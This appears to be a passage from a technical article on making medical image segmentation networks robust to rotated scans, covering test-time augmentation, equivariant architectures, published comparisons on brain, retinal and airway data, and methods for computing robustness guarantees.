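Averaging predictions over mirrored copies can leave the left and right labels of paired organs tied. Suppose a network outlines both kidneys perfectly but labels each one by its side of the array. Four of the eight copies are flipped from left to right, and the network swaps the kidney labels in those. After the software flips the outputs back, every kidney voxel has four votes for "left" and four for "right". A developer who switches off left–right mirroring in training therefore has to switch it off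 when averaging predictions too.

TorchIO classes flips as lossless and affine transformations as lossy, and averaging predictions over copies of an image rotated by 10 degrees blurs the borders a little. But those copies are much closer to the images most networks were trained on, and they are the safer choice for a network that fails on images turned on their side.

### Disagreement between copies as a warning

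The outputs that go into the average can also show where the network is unsure. *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (2018) notes that earlier work had used test-time averaging to improve accuracy, without a theory behind it, and develops it into an estimate of uncertainty for segmentation. A simple measure, which *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* uses, is the variance at each pixel:

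$$u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - \bar{p})^2,$$

where p_k is the probability from copy k after turning it back and p̄ is the average. For the brainstem voxel above, u is 0.12. The highest possible value is 0.25, when half the copies give 0 and the other half give 1. Software can colour the pixels with high variance so that a clinician looks there first, or send the whole scan for manual outlining.

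Variance can be high even when the mask is correct. If the copies are rotated, a network that works only on upright heads would produce a warning on every scan, including the upright ones it segments correctly, and clinicians would soon ignore the warnings. Left–right flips would cause the same problem for paired organs. The choice of transformations therefore affects how useful the warning is, and *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists the effect of different augmentations on the uncertainty estimate as a major open question. A hospital would have to set its warning threshold on scans with reference contours, using the same transformations as in routine work.

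Low variance does not prove that a mask is correct either. If the network gives the brainstem voxel a probability of 0.05 in all four copies, the variance is 0 but the voxel is still missing from the mask. The same error tends to appear in every copy when its cause rotates with the scan. For example, a breathing tube stays in the mouth at every angle, so a network trained only on scans without one may segment the oral cavity incorrectly in the same way each time. There is also no disagreement when every copy produces an empty mask, so software that relies on disagreement to find errors needs a separate check for organs that should be in the scan but have no mask.

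## Networks whose output turns with the input

Averaging over four quarter-turns makes any network equivariant under those turns, but it happens after training, so it can't improve what the network has learned. Other designs build equivariance into every layer. If two layers g and h are both equivariant, so is the chain of the two:

$$h(g(Tx)) = h(T g(x)) = T\,h(g(x)).$$

A single ordinary layer can stop a network's output from rotating with its input. When Xu and colleagues replaced only a few layers of a U-Net with equivariant ones, its IoU on randomly rotated satellite images stayed at about 0.76. Replacing all the layers raised it to 0.85.

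### Group convolutions

A group convolution applies turned copies of every kernel. Let R be an anticlockwise quarter-turn and k the vertical-edge kernel used earlier to show why ordinary convolution is not equivariant. Its four copies are

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad Rk = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},\quad R^2k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix},\quad R^3k = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

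Four copies of a filter k, each a quarter-turn from the last, give 3, 0, −3 and 0 on a patch with a vertical edge. When the patch is also given a quarter-turn, they give 0, 3, 0 and −3, so the response to the edge has moved from the first feature map to the second. In general, if R is a quarter-turn and F_i is the map from the copy R^i k, turning the scan by R replaces F_i with R F_{i−1}, where F_{−1} means F_3.

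The next layer has to treat the four maps alike. It learns four kernels ψ₀ to ψ₃ and computes

$$G_j = \sum_{i=0}^{3} \big(R^j \psi_{i-j}\big) * F_i.$$

The choice of kernel depends only on i − j, the angle between the two orientations. Replacing F_i with R F_{i−1} changes G_j to R G_{j−1}. This layer's maps therefore behave like those of the previous layer, so a designer can stack any number of these layers. If the network learns that two edges at a right angle form a corner, it recognises that corner in all four orientations. The last layer convolves each of the four maps with a matching turned kernel and adds the results to produce a single output that turns with the scan.

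The main drawback is memory use. In three dimensions, a kernel needs a copy for each of the 24 rotations of a cube (48 with mirror images), so it produces 24 feature maps instead of one. The brain networks of Diaz and colleagues process blocks of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels with 30 feature maps in the top layer. At four bytes per value, those maps take up 0.25 GB, and 24 copies of each would need 6 GB. Training has to store the maps of many such layers. In their group-convolution networks, Diaz and colleagues had enough memory for only four orientations, the original and three half-turns.

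Keeping only the largest of the 24 values at each voxel after every layer saves most of this memory, but later layers then can't use the orientation of the pattern that the kernel detected.

### Steerable kernels

If a patient lies 20 degrees off straight, that rotation is not one of the 24 rotations of a cube. Steerable kernels cover the angles in between, because their response at any angle is a fixed combination of a few responses.

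Together, the edge kernels k and Rk produce an output that turns with the input. If the brightness rises steadily by g per pixel in a direction θ, k gives 6g cos θ and Rk gives 6g sin θ. These two numbers are the components of an arrow of length 6g that points in the direction θ. If the scan turns by 20 degrees, the arrow turns by 20 degrees and keeps its length.

In three dimensions, a steerable kernel has the form

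$$\varphi(\|x\|)\; Y^{l}\!\left(\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right).$$

The radial function φ sets how the weights change with distance from the kernel's centre, and the spherical harmonic Y^l sets how they change with direction. Y⁰ is the same in all directions. Y¹ has three parts, proportional to x, y and z, which detect edges as k and Rk do. Y² has five parts, built from products of two coordinates, and responds to shapes such as tubes and sheets. Training adjusts only the radial part, which Diaz and colleagues build from five fixed functions with learned weights.

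The features in such a network are of different types:

| Feature | Order l | Numbers per voxel | When the scan turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0 | 1 | Moves with the scan and keeps its value |
| Vector | 1 | 3 | Moves with the scan and turns |
| Rank-2 tensor | 2 | 5 | Moves with the scan, and its five numbers mix by a fixed rule |

The main network of Diaz and colleagues has 8 scalars, 4 vectors and 2 tensors in its top layer, which makes 8 + 12 + 10 = 30 numbers per voxel. A kernel of order l can turn a feature of order l₁ into one of order l₂ only if

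$$|l_1 - l_2| \le l \le l_1 + l_2.$$

Mapping a scalar to a vector requires l = 1 and resembles taking a gradient, while mapping a scalar to a scalar allows only l = 0.

The rest of the U-Net has to change too. Many networks replace negative values with zero after each convolution. Applied to a vector's separate components, this step turns (3, −3) into (3, 0), shortening it from 4.2 to 3, but does not change (4.2, 0), which is the same vector turned by 45 degrees. The equivariant U-Net instead multiplies the whole vector by a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from a scalar feature. Its pooling step keeps the longest vector in each block. After training, software can convert the steerable kernels into ordinary ones, so the extra arithmetic slows training but not the segmentation of a patient's scan.

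### Centrally symmetric kernels

The simplest equivariant design uses rotationally symmetric kernels. *SRE-Conv* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides each k × k kernel into rings and gives each ring a single weight. A kernel has ⌊k/2⌋ + 2 weights, so a 9 × 9 kernel needs 6 instead of 81. This makes large kernels practical, and the network needs no extra feature maps.

The filters that provide this saving lose directional information. Suppose a horizontal vessel fills the left, centre and right cells of a 3 × 3 patch, and a bent one fills the left, centre and top cells. A filter with weight w₀ at the centre and w₁ at the middle of each side gives w₀ + 2w₁ for both patches, whatever the weights. The responses at neighbouring positions differ, so later layers can recover part of the difference.

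A steerable network with only scalar features is of this kind, because a step from scalar to scalar allows only Y⁰. Diaz and colleagues trained one for comparison, with 30 scalars instead of the mixture of types. The Dice score fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for the hippocampus and from 0.85 to 0.83 for the pallidum, but stayed at 0.89 for the lateral ventricles, which are easy to distinguish by brightness. Using more directional features can also lower the score, as the pallidum's fell to 0.74 with four features of each type.

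The loss can be much larger when orientation helps identify the structure. Du and colleagues tested classification networks trained without rotation. On 3D organ images, an ordinary network identified 95.7% of the organs correctly and the symmetric one 74.8%. On rotated copies, the ordinary network fell to 56.1% and the symmetric one to 65.2%. For nodules, which have no usual orientation, the symmetric network was better on both the original images (88.7% against 85.5%) and the rotated ones (88.3% against 84.6%).

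Ring-shaped weights also give the same response to a structure and its mirror image, so a network built from them can tell the left kidney from the right only by asymmetric neighbours such as the liver. A steerable network that is equivariant under rotations but not reflections can also identify the patient's right from the directions of the front of the body and the head, if both are in view. The cross product of a vector towards the front and a vector towards the head points to the patient's right, however the scan is rotated.

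### Why a voxel grid makes equivariance approximate

Equivariance at every angle holds for continuous images but can fail on a scan, which is a grid of samples. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with 4 at its centre, −1 at the middle of each side and 0 in the corners is symmetric under quarter-turns. If dark pixels are 0 and bright pixels are 1, a dark pixel next to a vertical edge has one bright neighbour at its sides, so the kernel gives −1. A dark pixel next to a diagonal edge has two, so the kernel gives −2. Turning the edge by 45 degrees therefore doubles the response. Larger kernels sample the circle more finely, and Diaz and colleagues chose 5 × 5 × 5 kernels partly because smaller ones represent the higher spherical harmonics poorly.

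Pooling can stop a network's output from turning with its input, even for exact quarter-turns. If a row has seven pixels and the network pools them in pairs, it leaves out the last pixel. After a half-turn, it leaves out the pixel that used to be first. A convolution that moves two pixels at a time has the same problem when its steps don't fit the image evenly. PreCM solves this by turning the padding together with the kernel. If the upright kernel needs an extra column of zeros on the right, the copy turned by 90 degrees gets an extra row at the top, so both cover the same pixels.

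This correction makes the U-Net of Xu and colleagues exactly equivariant under quarter-turns. On their retinal images, three older equivariant designs changed 1.2% to 1.4% of the pixels under quarter-turns, probably partly because of such misfits. At random angles, 1.5% of the pixels changed with PreCM, compared with 2.8% for an ordinary U-Net.

The interpolation and filled corners described earlier also change the rotated scan before the network receives it, and no architecture can undo that. When software divides the scan into patches, the patch borders also cause errors inside the scan, because the patches stay aligned with the array while the organ turns.

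Diaz and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, but they go too far when they write that equivariance "mathematically guarantees good performance" in unseen orientations. An equivariant network can be equally wrong at every angle.

### Brain MRI with three levels of augmentation

Diaz and colleagues compared their steerable U-Net with an ordinary one built with the nnU-Net library. Both networks outlined seven brain structures, with labels that did not distinguish left from right. The scans came from Mindboggle, a public collection of labelled brain MRI, and were split into 7 for training, 3 for validation and 10 for testing. Diaz and colleagues trained the ordinary U-Net without rotations, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, and with rotations of up to 360 degrees. The scores below are means over the seven structures in unrotated test scans.

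| Network | Dice, unrotated | Result on rotated scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no augmentation | 0.89 | Declined steadily, even below 20° |
| Ordinary, up to 20° | 0.84 | Little better than no augmentation |
| Ordinary, full circle | 0.86 | Nearly level, except for the hippocampus |
| Steerable | 0.88 | Level apart from small fluctuations |
| Group convolution, 8 features | 0.80 | Robust in tests up to 20° |
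| Group convolution, 30 features | 0.82 | Robust in tests up to 20° |

The steerable network kept its accuracy at angles absent from its training data, and scored at most 0.01 lower on upright scans than the best ordinary network. Full augmentation came close to the steerable network and, according to the paper, performed on par with it except on the hippocampus and the pallidum.

The poor result from training with rotations of up to 20 degrees is harder to believe, because those scans covered exactly the range in which the unaugmented network's performance was already declining, and should have helped there. Diaz and colleagues suggest that interpolation damaged the training images or their masks, but the network trained on the full circle also learned from interpolated images, and it did better. The training settings may have suited some networks more than others, since the researchers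 used the same learning rate for all of them and did not tune each one. They also concede that the Mindboggle tests are too small to show a significant difference between the methods. So although the experiment is good evidence that the steerable network tolerates rotation, it is only weak evidence that moderate augmentation doesn't help.

The unaugmented baseline is also not what most developers would use, because nnU-Net rotates training scans by default.

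#### Brain tumours and small training sets

The main evidence for data efficiency is a larger experiment by the same researchers, with 340 training scans and 49 test scans of brain tumours. On upright scans, the steerable network had a Dice score of 0.92 for the whole tumour, 0.88 for its core and 0.85 for the part that takes up contrast agent. The unaugmented U-Net had 0.90, 0.84 and 0.78. Full rotation augmentation did not improve any of these scores. The steerable network's advantage was largest when the researchers trained on the smallest subsets of the data.

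Equivariant networks, whose output turns with the input, suit tumours because these can grow in any direction. Such a network learns a border pattern once, whereas an ordinary network has to learn it separately at each angle. Training the steerable network took 13.3 GB of memory and 518 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 7.8 GB and 400 seconds for the ordinary network.

### Retinal vessels and the size of the gain

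Vessels run in all directions, so they should suit an equivariant network. *Improved Vessel Segmentation with Symmetric Rotation-Equivariant U-Net* tests one with ring-shaped kernels on DRIVE, a set of 40 retinal photographs, half of them for training. All the networks trained with flips and quarter-turns. The paper reports the IoU on the original images and the average over rotations of up to 5 degrees either way:

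| Method | Parameters (millions) | IoU at 0° | IoU over ±5° | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary U-Net | 0.48 | 0.667 | 0.660 | 0.007 |
| Group-convolution U-Net | 1.92 | 0.671 | 0.664 | 0.007 |
| Steerable U-Net | 0.72 | 0.643 | 0.635 | 0.008 |
| FR U-Net, a specialised vessel network | 6.97 | 0.679 | 0.672 | 0.007 |
| Symmetric-kernel U-Net | 0.12 | 0.680 | 0.674 | 0.006 |
| Frangi filter | – | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.003 |

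Rotations of 5 degrees are too small to separate these networks. The ordinary U-Net loses 0.007 and the symmetric network loses 0.006, although the paper describes a "stark performance disparity" in the ordinary U-Net when the images are rotated. Part of each loss probably comes from resampling the images and their thin vessel masks, since even the Frangi filter, a classical method designed to treat all directions alike, loses 0.003.

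The more impressive result is the symmetric network's accuracy with a quarter of the ordinary U-Net's parameters, though that accuracy depends on the kernel sizes. With 9 × 9, 7 × 7 and 5 × 5 kernels at successive levels, its mean Dice score on the rotated test images was about 0.805, compared with 0.795 for the ordinary U-Net. Three other combinations scored between 0.792 and 0.796. The paper compares the combinations on the test images themselves, so the advantage could be smaller on new images.

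Xu and colleagues rotated the test images from the same collection by random angles over the full circle. The ordinary U-Net's IoU was 0.632 and PreCM's was 0.692. Training the ordinary U-Net on added copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gave 0.691, which closed almost the whole gap. Xu and colleagues argue that PreCM reaches this accuracy with a quarter of the training images, but the extra images are rotated copies, so clinicians don't need to outline them. For SegNet, another of the six networks tested, PreCM kept a clear lead over augmentation (0.613 against 0.564).

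PreCM has four times as many kernels for each pair of features, so the researchers halved the number of features to keep the parameter count similar. The network still used 2.2 times as much memory as the ordinary U-Net, and it processed 95 images per second, compared with 149 for the U-Net and 18 for the older E2CNN design.

### Tilted airways and a stronger test of augmentation

The best evidence against relying on augmentation comes from tilted CT scans of the lungs. In *A Bispectral 3D U-Net for Rotation Robustness in Medical Segmentation*, Chevalley, Oreiller and colleagues compared an nnU-Net trained on images rotated by up to 180 degrees about each axis with two rotation-robust designs. Their own network describes the surroundings of each voxel with spherical harmonics, then multiplies the resulting numbers in combinations that don't change under rotation (the bispectrum). In theory,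 two neighbourhoods have the same bispectrum only if one is a rotated copy of the other. The bispectrum can therefore distinguish a straight vessel from a bent one, unlike ring-shaped weights.

The researchers tested the networks on 52 MRI scans of the hippocampus and 22 CT scans of the airways. They used the 24 right-angle rotations and a set of 13 tilts of up to 45 degrees. The mean Dice scores were:

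| Network | Hippocampus: right angles | Hippocampus: tilts | Airways: right angles | Airways: tilts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net with full augmentation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| XEdgeConv, an earlier robust design | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Bispectral U-Net | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

On the tilted airways, the augmented nnU-Net scored 0.18 lower than the bispectral network, even though its training had included such tilts. A test restricted to right-angle rotations would not have shown this gap.

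The bispectral network unexpectedly scored higher on tilted airways than on airways rotated by right angles. Only the tilts require interpolation, so an equivariant network should do equally well or slightly worse on them. Resampling may have removed the thinnest branches from the reference masks, which would make the tilted task easier, but that would have helped the other networks too.

Memory also limited the experiment to small blocks of 56 × 56 × 56 voxels, and the networks trained on the airways for 50 passes through the data. Augmentation over all orientations gives a network much more to learn, so the nnU-Net might have narrowed the gap with larger blocks or longer training. The bispectral network used up to 70 GB of memory to train on one block at a time, and Chevalley and colleagues report that it segments new scans slowly.

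### Equivariance on surface meshes

A surface mesh has no voxel grid, which removes most of the sampling problem. Saragih proposes EAMS, a network that labels the vertices, edges or triangles of an anatomical surface. These labels should stay the same when the mesh rotates, because each belongs to a part of the surface and moves with it.

Each vertex i starts with numbers h_i that describe the local shape. One set describes how heat would spread from that point over the surface, which depends only on the surface itself. The vertex then receives a message from each neighbour j,

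$$m_{ij} = \phi_e\big(h_i,\, h_j,\, e_{ij},\, \|x_i - x_j\|^2\big),$$

where φ_e is a small trained network and e_ij holds properties of the edge, such as the angle between the triangles on either side. Similar messages use the areas of the surrounding triangles. The network adds up the messages, updates h_i and repeats the process. Distances, angles and areas don't change under rotation, so neither do the messages. EAMS also updates the vertex positions, using only edge directions and triangle normals, which turn with the mesh. A few additional "virtual nodes" exchange messages with all vertices and carry information across the surface.

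Local shape is not enough to name a tooth or find a ligament. For teeth and livers, Saragih therefore calculates axes from the shape by principal component analysis and gives each vertex its position along them. Principal component analysis finds the line of each axis but not its direction. For teeth, the curve of the dental arch identifies the front, but a half-turn about the front-to-back axis remains unresolved, so the network is not exactly invariant on dental scans.

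As described earlier, ordinary mesh networks lost much of their accuracy on rotated scans. For each structure, the table compares the virtual-node version of EAMS to the ordinary network that did best on upright scans. All of these networks trained with the same range of rotations.

| Structure (score, %) | Ordinary: upright | Ordinary: 40° | EAMS: upright | EAMS: 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aneurysm (Dice) | 88.2 | 81.8 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
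| Teeth and gums (IoU) | 81.1 | 52.3 | 79.7 | 80.1 |
| Liver ridge (Dice) | 59.9 | 40.1 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Falciform ligament (Dice) | 44.1 | 6.2 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often scans are rotated. If a share p of scans are rotated by 40 degrees and the rest are upright, EAMS has the higher average score for teeth once p exceeds about 5%. For the falciform ligament, p would have to exceed about 60%, and a score of 21% is hardly useful.

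### Equivariance or augmentation

Augmentation doesn't slow the finished network, and a developer can match the training rotations to those seen in the clinic, with many small tilts and few large ones. An equivariant network treats all the angles it covers alike, so it can't use the fact that patients are rarely scanned upside down, even when that would help identify an organ. Diaz and colleagues say that in acute stroke the angle of the head may be related to the patient's deficit, but they consider such a link spurious and would rather have a network ignore it.

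Equivariance is more attractive when there are few training scans, when structures run in all directions, or when the angles are unknown in advance. It can also help with parts of the body that turn separately. In a bent neck, for example, each vertebra tilts by a different amount. A small equivariant kernel responds to each vertebra at its own angle, whereas rotating a whole training scan turns them all by the same amount. None of these experiments tested bent necks.

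Being described as equivariant isn't enough reason to choose a network either. On the prostate images of Chen, Du and colleagues, E2CNN's segmentations matched the pathologists' labels no better than the ordinary network's (Dice 0.82 against 0.83), although the network with symmetric kernels did better than both. A commercial tool may also run an ordinary localisation stage before its equivariant segmentation network, and that stage can still miss the organ.

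None of these designs corrects for changes in tissue shape. For prone patients, a developer still needs real prone scans in training, just as with augmentation.

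## Computing guarantees over a range of angles

A rotation sweep from −20 to 20 degrees in 1-degree steps tests 41 angles but none between them. The score usually changes little within a step, but it could drop suddenly. For example, a localisation stage could switch to the wrong region at 7.4 degrees and back to the right one at 7.8.

Verification methods close these gaps by computing limits on a network's output for every angle in a range at once. Researchers have done this for rotation with fairly small image classifiers. The work on medical segmentation described below covers other image changes, such as added noise.

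### Interval bounds and splitting

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, use interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the calculation with a lower and an upper limit. For a classification network, it has three steps:

1. Compute the limits of each pixel's brightness over a small range of angles.
2. Pass these limits through the network, layer by layer, to get limits on the score of each class.
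3. Check whether the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limits for all the others. If it is, the network gives the right answer at every angle in the range.

For example, a pixel might lie 10 pixels to the right of the centre of rotation, in a dark row (brightness 0) just above a bright one (brightness 1). After a rotation by a small angle θ, the software reads this pixel's value from a point 10 sin θ pixels lower, so linear interpolation gives a brightness of about 10 sin θ. For angles between 0 and 2 degrees, the brightness therefore lies between 0 and 0.35.

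For a layer with weights W and bias b, let m hold the midpoints of the incoming limits and r their half-widths. The outgoing limits are

$$(Wm + b) \pm |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. If the network then replaces negative values with zero, the software does the same to both limits.

These limits are safe but often too wide, because they don't reflect that all pixels turn by the same angle. Suppose a kernel subtracts one pixel from another, and the two are equally bright at every angle. The true difference is always 0, but if each pixel's limits are 0 and 0.35, the computed limits for the difference are −0.35 and 0.35.

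Splitting the range reduces this error. Between 0 and 1 degree, both pixels lie between 0 and 0.17, and between 1 and 2 degrees, they lie between 0.17 and 0.35. The limits on the difference are about ±0.17 in each half. If the check succeeds for every piece, it holds for every angle in the range. If it fails for a piece, the network may still be correct at those angles, and the software can split that piece again.

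Yang and colleagues also trained their networks to have narrow limits. For each training image x with label y, the software draws an angle θ and minimises

$$\kappa\,\ell\big(f(x_\theta),\, y\big) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(\hat f(x_{\theta\pm\nu}),\, y\big).$$

Here ℓ is the usual loss, x_θ is the rotated image, and f̂ gives the worst-case scores over angles within ν of θ. The weight κ falls from 1 to 0.5 during training. The results for rotation were:

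| Images | Network | Range | Accuracy without rotation | Share with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | ±30° | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 3 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | ±10° | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) | 5 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | ±5° | 26.0% | 13.1% |
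| Tiny ImageNet | WideResNet, a larger network | ±5° | 32.2% | 17.4% |

The digits needed pieces of 0.25 degrees, or 240 per image. Tiny ImageNet needed pieces of 0.001 degrees, or 10,000 per image, even though the images were only 56 pixels wide.

The computed limits depend heavily on the special training. Yang and colleagues also tested networks that predict a steering angle from a road image, rotating the images by up to 2 degrees. The average worst-case error was 8 degrees with their training method and 98 degrees with ordinary training, even though the ordinary network had also trained on rotated images. The ordinary network's computed limits allowed almost any steering angle. An ordinary segmentation network would probably get similarly useless limits.

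A CT or MRI scan would also need far more pieces. Dividing a range of ±20 degrees about each of three axes into 0.25-degree pieces gives 160³, or about 4.1 million, combinations. At 30 seconds each, one scan would take almost four years. Larger images make the problem worse, because the same rotation moves a pixel at the edge of a 512-pixel slice nine times as far as one at the edge of a 56-pixel photograph.

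### Piecewise linear bounds

Tighter limits on each pixel reduce the need for splitting. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, enclose the curve of a pixel's brightness between straight lines that depend on the angle:

$$\max_j\,(\underline{w}_j\theta + \underline{b}_j) \;\le\; \text{brightness}(\theta) \;\le\; \min_j\,(\overline{w}_j\theta + \overline{b}_j).$$

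Suppose a thin bright vessel passes over a pixel as the image turns. The pixel's brightness rises steadily from 0 to 1 between 0 and 5 degrees, then falls steadily back to 0 at 10 degrees. Interval limits of 0 and 1 enclose an area of 10 (brightness times degrees). A single straight line above the curve and another below it enclose at least as much area. Using two lines above the curve, one for the rise and one for the fall, matches it exactly and halves the area to 5.

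The software samples some angles and fits lines that bound the curve at those angles. The curve may still cross the lines between samples, so the software calculates an upper limit on how far it could cross them anywhere in the range, based on how fast the brightness can change with the angle. It then shifts the lines by that amount.

Batten and colleagues tested 50 MNIST digits without splitting the range and allowed 30 minutes per image. They compared a single line on each side with two:

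| Network | Rotation | Guarantee, one line | Guarantee, two lines | Wrong answer found, two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 fully connected layers | 5° | 26% | 28% | 72% |
| 6 fully connected layers | 15° | 0% | 2% | 32% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 10° | 20% | 48% | 0% |

Each fully connected layer had 256 units. The remaining images were undecided, including 52% of the digits for the convolutional network.

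Splitting still helped. For a slightly larger convolutional network, Batten and colleagues divided a 30-degree rotation into ten pieces of 3 degrees and got a guarantee for 92.9% of digits, compared with 90.8% using single lines. On CIFAR10, with a 2-degree rotation and a 2% shear, they got a guarantee for 66.0% of images, compared with 65.0% using single lines. The second line helps less when the pieces are small, because the brightness curve is nearly straight within each piece. Each piece also requires another run of a slow verification program, so this method can't use thousands of pieces as Yang and colleagues did.

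### Guarantees against added noise

Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, describe their work as the first to certify medical segmentation. They use randomized smoothing, which adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, segments each copy, and takes the most frequent label at each pixel. If a label occurs with probability p, this majority label can't change under any added perturbation smaller than

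$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a perturbation is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixels. The software can only estimate p, from 100 noisy copies in this study. Where it can't confirm that p is above 0.75, it assigns no label (it abstains). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, R is 0.17.

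The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the network. It holds only with a stated confidence, which the researchers correct for the large number of pixels. Without this correction, an error rate of 0.1% per pixel would produce about 262 false guarantees in a 512 × 512 image.

Laousy and colleagues first run each copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, so that the noise doesn't spoil the masks. On chest X-rays, their best network had a certified Dice score of 0.95 for the lungs at R = 0.17 and 0.90 at R = 0.67. For the clavicles, which are much smaller, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.28. They also tested the method on skin lesion and colonoscopy images.

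None of these guarantees covers rotation, which usually causes a much larger L2 change than they allow. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and an edge 100 pixels long has a contrast of 0.5, moving the edge by one pixel changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each. The L2 norm of this change is 5, more than seven times the largest radius in the study. A radius of 0.67 would cover a shift of only 0.13 pixels, and a rotation of 0.08 degrees moves an edge 100 pixels from the centre that far. Rotation also moves the correct mask, but these guarantees are for a mask that stays in place.

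#### Limiting how fast the output can change

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) avoid the repeated runs by building networks whose output can't change faster than a known rate L, called the Lipschitz constant. If a pixel's highest class score exceeds the second highest by M, its label can't change under an added perturbation with an L2 norm below M/(√2 L).

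The same limit restricts how many pixels can change together. The squares of their individual radii can add up to at most ε², where ε is the perturbation's size. If every pixel has a radius of 0.05 and ε is 0.1, at most 0.1²/0.05² = 4 pixels can change at once, although any single pixel could change on its own.

The method takes about 0.1 seconds for a 1024 × 1024 street scene, but restricting the network lowers its accuracy. When Massena and colleagues trained networks for accuracy on street scenes, mean IoU was 52% with the restriction and 65% without it.

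Their medical test used colonoscopy images of polyps. The network was guaranteed to miss no more than 61% of the polyp pixels at ε = 0.1 and no more than 87% at ε = 0.3. These are worst-case limits, so the actual losses may be much smaller, but the limits are too weak to assure a clinician that the network would still outline the polyp correctly. As with randomized smoothing, the guarantee covers only small added perturbations, not rotation, even though the training included rotated images.

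### From guaranteed pixels to IoU

Guarantees for individual pixels give a lower limit on IoU. Let the reference mask A stay fixed, let a be the number of its pixels that the network is guaranteed to label as organ, and let b be the number of background pixels without a guarantee. In the worst case, the network misses every other organ pixel and adds all b background pixels, so

$$\text{IoU} \ge \frac{a}{|A| + b}.$$

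If a reference mask has 1,000 pixels, 900 of which are guaranteed to be predicted as inside the mask, and 50 background pixels have no guarantee, then IoU is at least 900/1,050 = 0.86 and the Dice score is at least 0.92.

The certified Dice score of Laousy and colleagues leaves out pixels where the software abstains, so it is not a worst-case limit for the whole mask. In this example, the score would be 1.0 if the software abstained at the 100 uncertain organ pixels and the 50 uncertain background pixels.

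Massena and colleagues get a tighter limit by counting how many pixels can change together. For example, if the original mask is perfect and at most 60 of the 150 uncertain pixels can change at once, losing 60 organ pixels gives an IoU of 0.940, while losing 10 and adding all 50 uncertain background pixels gives 0.943. The software checks every way of dividing the changes between these two kinds of error and keeps the lowest IoU.

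### When the correct label changes with the angle

The formula needs a fixed reference mask, but the organ moves as the image rotates. A pixel near the organ's border may belong to the organ at 3.0 degrees and to the background at 3.5 degrees. Even a perfect network has to change that pixel's label, so no single label can be guaranteed for the whole piece.

The disc used earlier to illustrate scoring has a radius of 20 pixels, and its centre is 60 pixels from the centre of rotation. During a 1-degree rotation, about 1,215 pixels stay inside the disc throughout, and 1,299 are inside it at some point. If the software counts every pixel that changes as a possible error, the most it can guarantee for a perfect network is 1,215/1,299 = 0.94. The guarantee is 0.71 for a 5-degree piece and 0.99 for a 0.1-degree piece. The pieces therefore have to be small even if the limits on the network's scores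 are exact.

Rotating the output back before scoring keeps the reference mask the same at every angle, but the verification then has to include the backward rotation and its interpolation. It also has to account for both rotations using the same angle. Interval limits lose that connection, but linear bounds keep some of it, so they may be a better starting point.

The size of segmentation networks is another obstacle. Massena and colleagues report that even the leading verification competitions include only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. None of the rotation guarantees above is for a medical segmentation network, so a vendor who claims such a guarantee should have to say which network and range of angles it covers and how the proof handles the moving mask.

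### Probabilistic limits from random samples

A tester who accepts a small probability of error can work with much larger networks. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) analysed a U-Net with 14.8 million parameters that segments lungs on X-rays, and one with 5.5 million parameters for OCTA-500, a set of retinal images. The analyses took 5.6 and 9.8 minutes on average. The perturbations were darkened pixels and small added changes, not rotations.

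Their method, conformal inference, draws random perturbations of one image and measures how far the network's output for each differs from a simpler approximation. It uses the second-largest difference among 8,000 samples as the limit. If more than 0.1% of all perturbations exceeded this limit, at least eight samples would exceed it on average, and the probability that only one did would be about 0.3% or less. The limit therefore covers at least 99.9% of perturbations with 99.7% confidence.

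A tester can apply the same reasoning to rotation without access to the network's weights. The tester draws 299 angles at random from the range, segments the scan at each, and notes the lowest IoU. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of the angles in the range have an IoU at least that high, because if more than 1% had a lower one, the chance of missing them all in 299 draws would be less than 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.05. Random combinations of three angles also need 299 runs, which take about two and a half hours at 30 seconds each.

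This is weaker than a guarantee for every angle. The failure between 7.4 and 7.8 degrees in the opening example covers 1% of the 40-degree range, so 299 random angles would miss it about one time in 20, and a sweep at whole degrees would always miss it.

### From one scan to future patients

All these limits apply only to the image that the software analysed. A proof that covers every angle for one patient's scan doesn't cover the next patient's, because anatomy and image quality differ. The proof also covers only rotations computed in software with a particular interpolation method and fill value. When a patient turns over, their body also changes shape, which the proof doesn't cover.

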